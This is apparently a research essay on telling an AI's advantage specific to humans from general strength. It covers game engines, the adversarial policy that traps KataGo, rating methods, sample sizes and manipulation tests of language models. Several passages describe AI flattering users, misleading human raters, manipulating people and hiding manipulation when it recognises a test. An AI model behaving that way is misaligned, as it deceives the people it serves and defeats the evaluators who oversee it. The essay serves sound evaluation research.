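People already defer to AI without being fully aware of it. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that 86% of participants in one experiment followed Claude's advice, but only a small fraction acknowledged that it had played a part in their decision. Following good advice is sensible, so the 86% figure is not alarming by itself. But people who don't notice an adviser's influence may not know which of their opinions to re-examine if the adviser turns out to be unreliable. A chatbot that has learned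 to flatter its users could win their trust without giving good advice.

Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their persuaders and listeners were strangers, and that messages between friends, or from a doctor to a patient, can be unusually effective. The AI's lead might therefore not hold against someone the listener knows. By the same reasoning, an AI that someone has relied on every day for a year might be more persuasive than an unfamiliar one, but nobody has tested this. In the closest laboratory experiments, the trust game and *Learning to Lie*, the adversary had at most ten rounds to earn people's trust before it began to abuse that trust.

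## How to tell specialization against humans from general strength

The table below compares the main cases. "Untested" means nobody has compared how well the system does against people with how well it does against equally strong non-human opponents.

| System | Human data | What it aimed for | Non-human comparison | Human-specific advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel's anti-GM option | None | The initiative, unfamiliar positions | Other chess programs | Untested; it also helped against programs |
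| Contempt settings | None | Fewer draws with weaker opponents | Other engines | Untested |
| Komodo at two-pawn odds | None | Winning | An old version of Rybka | Probably negative |
| "Expector" in tag-team chess | Human games, through Maia | Winning chances | Weakened Stockfish | Found, but with Maia in place of people |
| Leela's odds networks | Human games, through imitations | Beating imitated humans | Kaufman's informal reports | Likely, size unknown |
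| Libratus and Pluribus | None, except bet sizes for Libratus | Winning in self-play | One earlier program, for Libratus | Untested |
| DORA | None | Winning in self-play | Other Diplomacy programs | None apparent |
| BRBot | Human games | Beating imitated humans | Other Diplomacy programs | Possible, but could be chance |
| Cicero | Human games and messages | A high score with human-like play | Only copies of itself | Untested |
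| Two-squares adversary | Records of human choices | Getting people to pick the target | Q-learning | Found in simulation |
| Language models after RLHF | Human ratings | Approval | None matched to the human raters | Untested |
| Conversational persuaders | Human writing, sometimes records of changed opinions | Changing people's minds | None | Untested |

Only the expector and the two-squares adversary gave a clear positive result, and both comparisons used imitations of people instead of real people. The most thorough demonstration of specialization comes from a program that is specialized against another program instead of against humans. It beats one of the strongest Go programs in the world but loses to human beginners.

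### The program that beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far better at Go than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates its rating at about 4500 when it examines 512 positions per move, compared with 3845 for the top human on the same scale.

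The researchers trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary began with random play and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. These predictions were good but imperfect because they left out KataGo's search. To give the adversary a chance of winning early on, the researchers started it against older, weaker versions of KataGo and later let KataGo search more.

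A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers closed this loophole with a handwritten rule and trained a new adversary, which found a deeper weakness. The table shows the new adversary's results against the ordinary version of KataGo.

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
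|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary wins by setting a trap. It plays poor moves from the start, and in one typical game KataGo put its chance of winning above 90% before move 10. The adversary then builds a small group that looks certain to be captured, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary surrounds the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% until just before it loses the ring, often until one move before. In the game mentioned above, KataGo could have escaped at any time before move 189, and Wang and colleagues think someone who had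 played Go for a few months might have seen how.

People can easily beat the adversary. A member of the research team who was a novice at Go beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It still used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves, which may have made it lose some games. The researchers doubt that a better model of people would have helped much, because the adversary did poorly even against some older versions of KataGo.

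Once the adversary had found the weakness, people could exploit it too. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. If an AI found a similar weakness in people, others could presumably learn to exploit it too.

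### Patching the weakness

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon lost all 50 of its games against a new version trained this way, even though that version searched only 32 positions per move. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version when it searched 4,096 positions per move.

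*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions and two other defences by training new adversaries against each one. In the results below, the defender examined 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| More training from ring positions, up to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | 42% |
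| A network design that compares distant parts of the board directly | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder but didn't stop them. After the nine rounds, the defender beat nearly all the attacks it had trained against, but it was still fooled by slightly different rings that look much the same to a person. Since the new network design had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its blind spots.

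Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) got better results with a mixed network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. It reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to 24% on 24 games that Wang's team had supplied. Those games were fixed, so a newly trained attacker would probably do better.

### Why ratings gave no warning

KataGo's rating came from games against other versions of KataGo and similar programs, none of which used the adversary's trick. The adversary's rating was that of a beginner, which implied it had practically no chance against KataGo. Both ratings predicted results against ordinary opponents reasonably well but were completely wrong for games between these two.

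Ratings fail here because they assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats people, and people beat the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three other Go programs: a version of DeepMind's AlphaGo with a network that evaluates positions, another version with a network that suggests moves, and a program called Zen.

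| Pairing | Actual score of the first program | Elo prediction | Prediction with extra numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (evaluation) against AlphaGo (moves) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo (moves) against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (evaluation) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. For the last column, Balduzzi and colleagues gave each player two extra numbers, a and b, besides the rating r. Player 1's lead over player 2 is then

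r₁ − r₂ + (a₁b₂ − b₁a₂)

The part in brackets describes how the players' styles interact. It can favour player A over B, B over C, and C over A, which a difference between ratings cannot do.

The same approach can measure human-specific advantage. In the earlier example, a chess program scores 76% against people and 64% against other programs, which correspond to leads of 200 and 100 Elo points. If the people and the other programs are evenly matched, the leads around the loop from the program to the people to the other programs and back are 200, 0 and −100. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that one set of ratings can fit all the results only if the leads around every such loop add up to zero. Here they add up to 100 points, which is the program's human-specific advantage.

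This calculation doesn't need a common rating scale for people and machines, and it corrects for a difference in strength between the people and the other programs. If the people turned out to be 30 points weaker, the sum would fall to 70.

A single rating would hide most of the program's extra advantage against people. If all three sides played each other equally often, the best-fitting ratings would predict that the program scores about 72% against people and 68% against other programs, when it actually scores 76% and 64%. Errors of four percentage points are easy to mistake for luck. If the rating came only from games between programs, as on most engine rating lists, the results against people wouldn't affect it.

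*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) presents a test of whether a single rating per player is adequate, and notes that a poor fit doesn't always mean that the players beat one another in a circle. The chess program above is an example, since it is the favourite against both kinds of opponent. Bertrand and colleagues show how to separate the circular part of the results when some pairings are missing or completely one-sided, as would often happen in games between people and machines.

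Such methods can detect specialization against people only if people are among the players. *Game Arena* found no circles among eight language models in 31,472 games of Werewolf, in which some players have secret roles and the others try to expose them. Every ranking method put the models in the same order. One of the models could still be unusually good at deceiving people, and games between models would not reveal it.

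### Training an opponent as a test

The KataGo result suggests testing a system by training an opponent specifically to beat it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, developed a general version of this test. They keep the system's strategy fixed and train the opponent by reinforcement learning. When the opponent searches ahead, it uses the system's strategy to predict replies. The opponent's winnings are a lower bound on how exploitable the system is.

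In Leduc poker, training an opponent to beat a specific program exposed far more weakness than ordinary games did. One program lost an average of 0.72 per game to a near-equilibrium opponent, but an opponent trained to beat it won 2.23, close to the theoretical maximum of 2.39. Timbers and colleagues also suggest recording how much training the opponent needs, because a strong chess program with one obscure weakness is much harder to exploit than a program that always resigns, even though the two are equally exploitable in theory.

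A system that specializes in beating people may well be exploitable, just as a rock-paper-scissors player who always plays paper is. But high exploitability doesn't prove specialization, because KataGo was also highly exploitable and had learned nothing specific to people. To find out whether a system exploits people, researchers have to compare how well it does against different kinds of opponents or change something about the system.

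### Comparing opponents

The most direct test is to have the system play both people and conventional programs of equal strength. A model that imitates humans, such as Maia, would be a useful third opponent. The system should also do well against Maia if it relies on typical human misjudgments, but less well if it benefits from tiredness or nerves, because Maia doesn't get tired or nervous. Kaufman's reports on Leela's odds bots fit the first pattern, though he gave no scores.

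A gap between people and one conventional program could also come from that program's quirks, so researchers should use several programs of different designs. Even then, the test would show that an advantage exists but not which human weakness is responsible.

A more detailed test would collect the mistakes that lost people their games against a system, then give the same positions to programs as strong as those players. If the programs usually avoided the mistakes, the system would be finding positions that are hard for people in particular. This reverses the definition by Tseng and colleagues, who call a Go program "human robust" if no opponent can make it commit a losing blunder that a human would avoid. The test needs fewer new games, but it would miss gradual harm such as fatigue.

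### Changing the system

*More search.* A player that wins by calculating better should improve when it calculates more. The KataGo adversary did best when it examined between 128 and 600 positions per move, and searching further didn't help. Leela's results at queen odds eventually got worse as it searched more with its ordinary search. Either pattern suggests that the system depends on predicting its opponent, but not that the opponent has to be human.

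Giving the opponent more time can help identify the weakness. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while examining a million positions per move, and let it examine a billion. It still chose a losing move every time, so lack of time wasn't the problem. A mistake that people stop making when they have an hour to think probably comes from time pressure, while one they keep making is more likely to come from misjudging the position.

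Researchers can replace the part of a system that predicts people with an equally large network trained on other data. If results against people fall and results against programs don't, the system was using what it had learned about people. Researchers can also improve only the opponent model. Wang and colleagues tried this with five positions in which their adversary had thrown away a win. When the adversary predicted not just the first choice of KataGo's network but also KataGo's search, it found the winning move in all five, although one took 100,000 simulated search steps.

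Specialization against humans is harder to tell from general strength in a language model, because the model learns about people from the same text it learns everything else from. Removing that text would also make the model worse at most other tasks.

*Limits on speed and length.* The AI persuader lost its lead over debaters when it had to match their speed and message length. Such limits can show that an advantage depends on speed or volume, but they often change other things too, such as how much people enjoy the conversation. In chess, researchers could repeat a match at several time limits against people, and against programs after cutting the programs' thinking time enough to weaken them as much as the people. Any extra advantage over the people in fast games would then come from how people play under time pressure, not just from their being weaker.

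For tasks with right answers, developers can train one copy of a model to win approval and another to be correct, then compare them to see what the approval reward adds. Wen's team did this and found that people approved fewer wrong answers from the copy trained to be correct. To tell whether the tricks learned by the other copy are specific to people, a machine judge that was as accurate as the human judges at the start must also rate both copies. This method can't be used for political opinions, because they have no correct answer to reward.

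Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity in two positions that were identical except for one stone, which completed the ring. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, but a few channels differed sharply in the next. Training KataGo to resist the attack changed the same channels. But the researchers already knew which positions to compare. Without that knowledge, inspection can easily miss a problem, as when a probe failed to detect the misleading answers of Wen's models.

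Researchers could look inside a system for predictions of what a person will do that differ from the best reply. Finding one wouldn't prove exploitation, since the chess model Maia predicts human mistakes without exploiting them. Researchers would also have to block the prediction and see whether the system did worse against people in particular.

### How many games a comparison needs

Suppose a system is evenly matched with one kind of opponent and 100 Elo points stronger against the other, so that it should score 50% against programs and 64% against people. For a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of games needed against each kind of opponent is about

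n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two expected scores, and 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)², which comes from the chosen levels of certainty. With p₁ = 0.64 and p₂ = 0.50, this gives 7.85 × 0.4804 / 0.0196, or about 192. Two hundred games against each kind of opponent would be enough if there are no draws and every game is independent.

| Expected scores | Human-specific advantage | Games against each kind of opponent |
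|---|---|---|
| 64% and 50% | 100 points | About 190 |
| 64% and 50%, with half the games drawn | 100 points | About 90 |
| 57% and 50% | 50 points | About 760 |
| 95% and 91% | 100 points | About 740 |

Halving the advantage means the test requires four times as many games. In the last row, the system is already 400 points stronger than the programs, so it wins nearly every game and the same advantage is much harder to see. A handicap that brings the scores closer to 50% would help, provided it affects both kinds of opponent equally.

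Games by the same person are not fully independent, because some people suit the system's style better than others. If ten people play 20 games each and the results of any two games by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the test needs almost twice as many games as it would if all games were independent. Having 200 people play one game each is better, although it gives them no chance to learn how to beat the system.

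These figures also assume that the people and the programs are equally strong. If they have to play each other to confirm this, chance affects a third set of results. A test then needs about 290 games in each pairing, or roughly 870 in all, to detect a 100-point advantage from the sum of the three leads.

No one in this field has run a comparison of that size with real people. Rebel played Anand only eight times, DORA and BRBot each played 50 games among people, and Cicero played 40 in its online league. Leela's odds bots have played far more games on Lichess, but players there choose the handicap and decide when to stop, which biases the results. A proper test would assign the opponents and fix the number of games in advance.

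### Tests of manipulation

Developers and governments have begun to test language models for manipulation. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for detecting and limiting dangerous capabilities. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation as one of four main areas of risk, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (April 2026) treats manipulation as a form of misuse and puts misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, in a separate category.

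Akbulut and colleagues used the company's method in their study of Gemini 3 Pro. Participants rated a policy, an investment or a food supplement before and after they talked to the model or read one-sided cards. They then decided whether to act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment. The researchers invented the charities, funds and supplements so that nobody would come to real harm.

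The researchers also had a language model count uses of eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. Gemini used at least one in 30.3% of its replies when they told it to, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions were often about equally successful. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds, while those in which the model disparaged others or made people doubt their surroundings were more likely to. These are correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt when people were already resisting.

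Gemini did best on investments and worst on health, where the cards were better at strengthening people's existing views than the version of Gemini that wasn't told to manipulate. The health cards looked like reviews from other users, which may have made them unusually persuasive. King (2026) concludes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that success in one area doesn't predict success in another, and warns that the results may not match behaviour outside the laboratory.

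The UK's AI Security Institute has focused on what makes models persuasive. Later training and instructions affect persuasiveness more than model size does, so a model could become more persuasive without its general ability improving as much.

The institute has also studied influence over longer periods. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* summarizes studies with nearly 100,000 participants. In some of these, people came to want more time with an AI companion while enjoying it less. Moderately friendly AI produced the strongest attachment, and emotional conversations had no lasting benefit for people's wellbeing. Wanting more of something one enjoys less looks much more like a human weakness than being convinced by a long list of facts does.

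None of these evaluations separates general persuasive skill from an advantage specific to persuading humans. Google DeepMind's comparison with cards shows whether a conversation with Gemini is more effective than a short text, but people are the audience in both cases. Counting manipulative tactics doesn't separate the two either. An invented statistic is manipulative but could fool a machine just as well, while an honest explanation suited to what a person already knows may depend on understanding people without being manipulative.

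### Finding a non-human listener

The main obstacle is that no non-human listener is known to be as persuadable as people, whereas a chess program can match a human player's strength. Researchers could try to find a language model whose opinions shift as much as people's do when skilled human persuaders argue with it, then test whether an AI persuader shifts people's opinions more than the model's. The result would depend heavily on which model they chose, so they would need to test several from different developers.

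Simulated people are a poor substitute for real ones. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones, probably because the simulated participants behaved differently. Komodo's developers sometimes chose the wrong settings after testing it against simulated humans, and the two-squares adversary's effect was about a quarter smaller on real people than on an imitation of them. A comparison that uses only simulated people could therefore find an advantage that doesn't exist against real people, or miss one that does.

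A language model may also behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. It could avoid manipulation during an experiment and use it later, when nobody is checking. Telling the model to manipulate people, as Google DeepMind did, makes the result depend less on what the model would choose to do, but the model could still perform below its ability. Test recognition is less of a problem with chess programs, which can't tell a test from an ordinary game. For language models, researchers would also have to study conversations outside experiments, where it is harder to establish what changed someone's mind.
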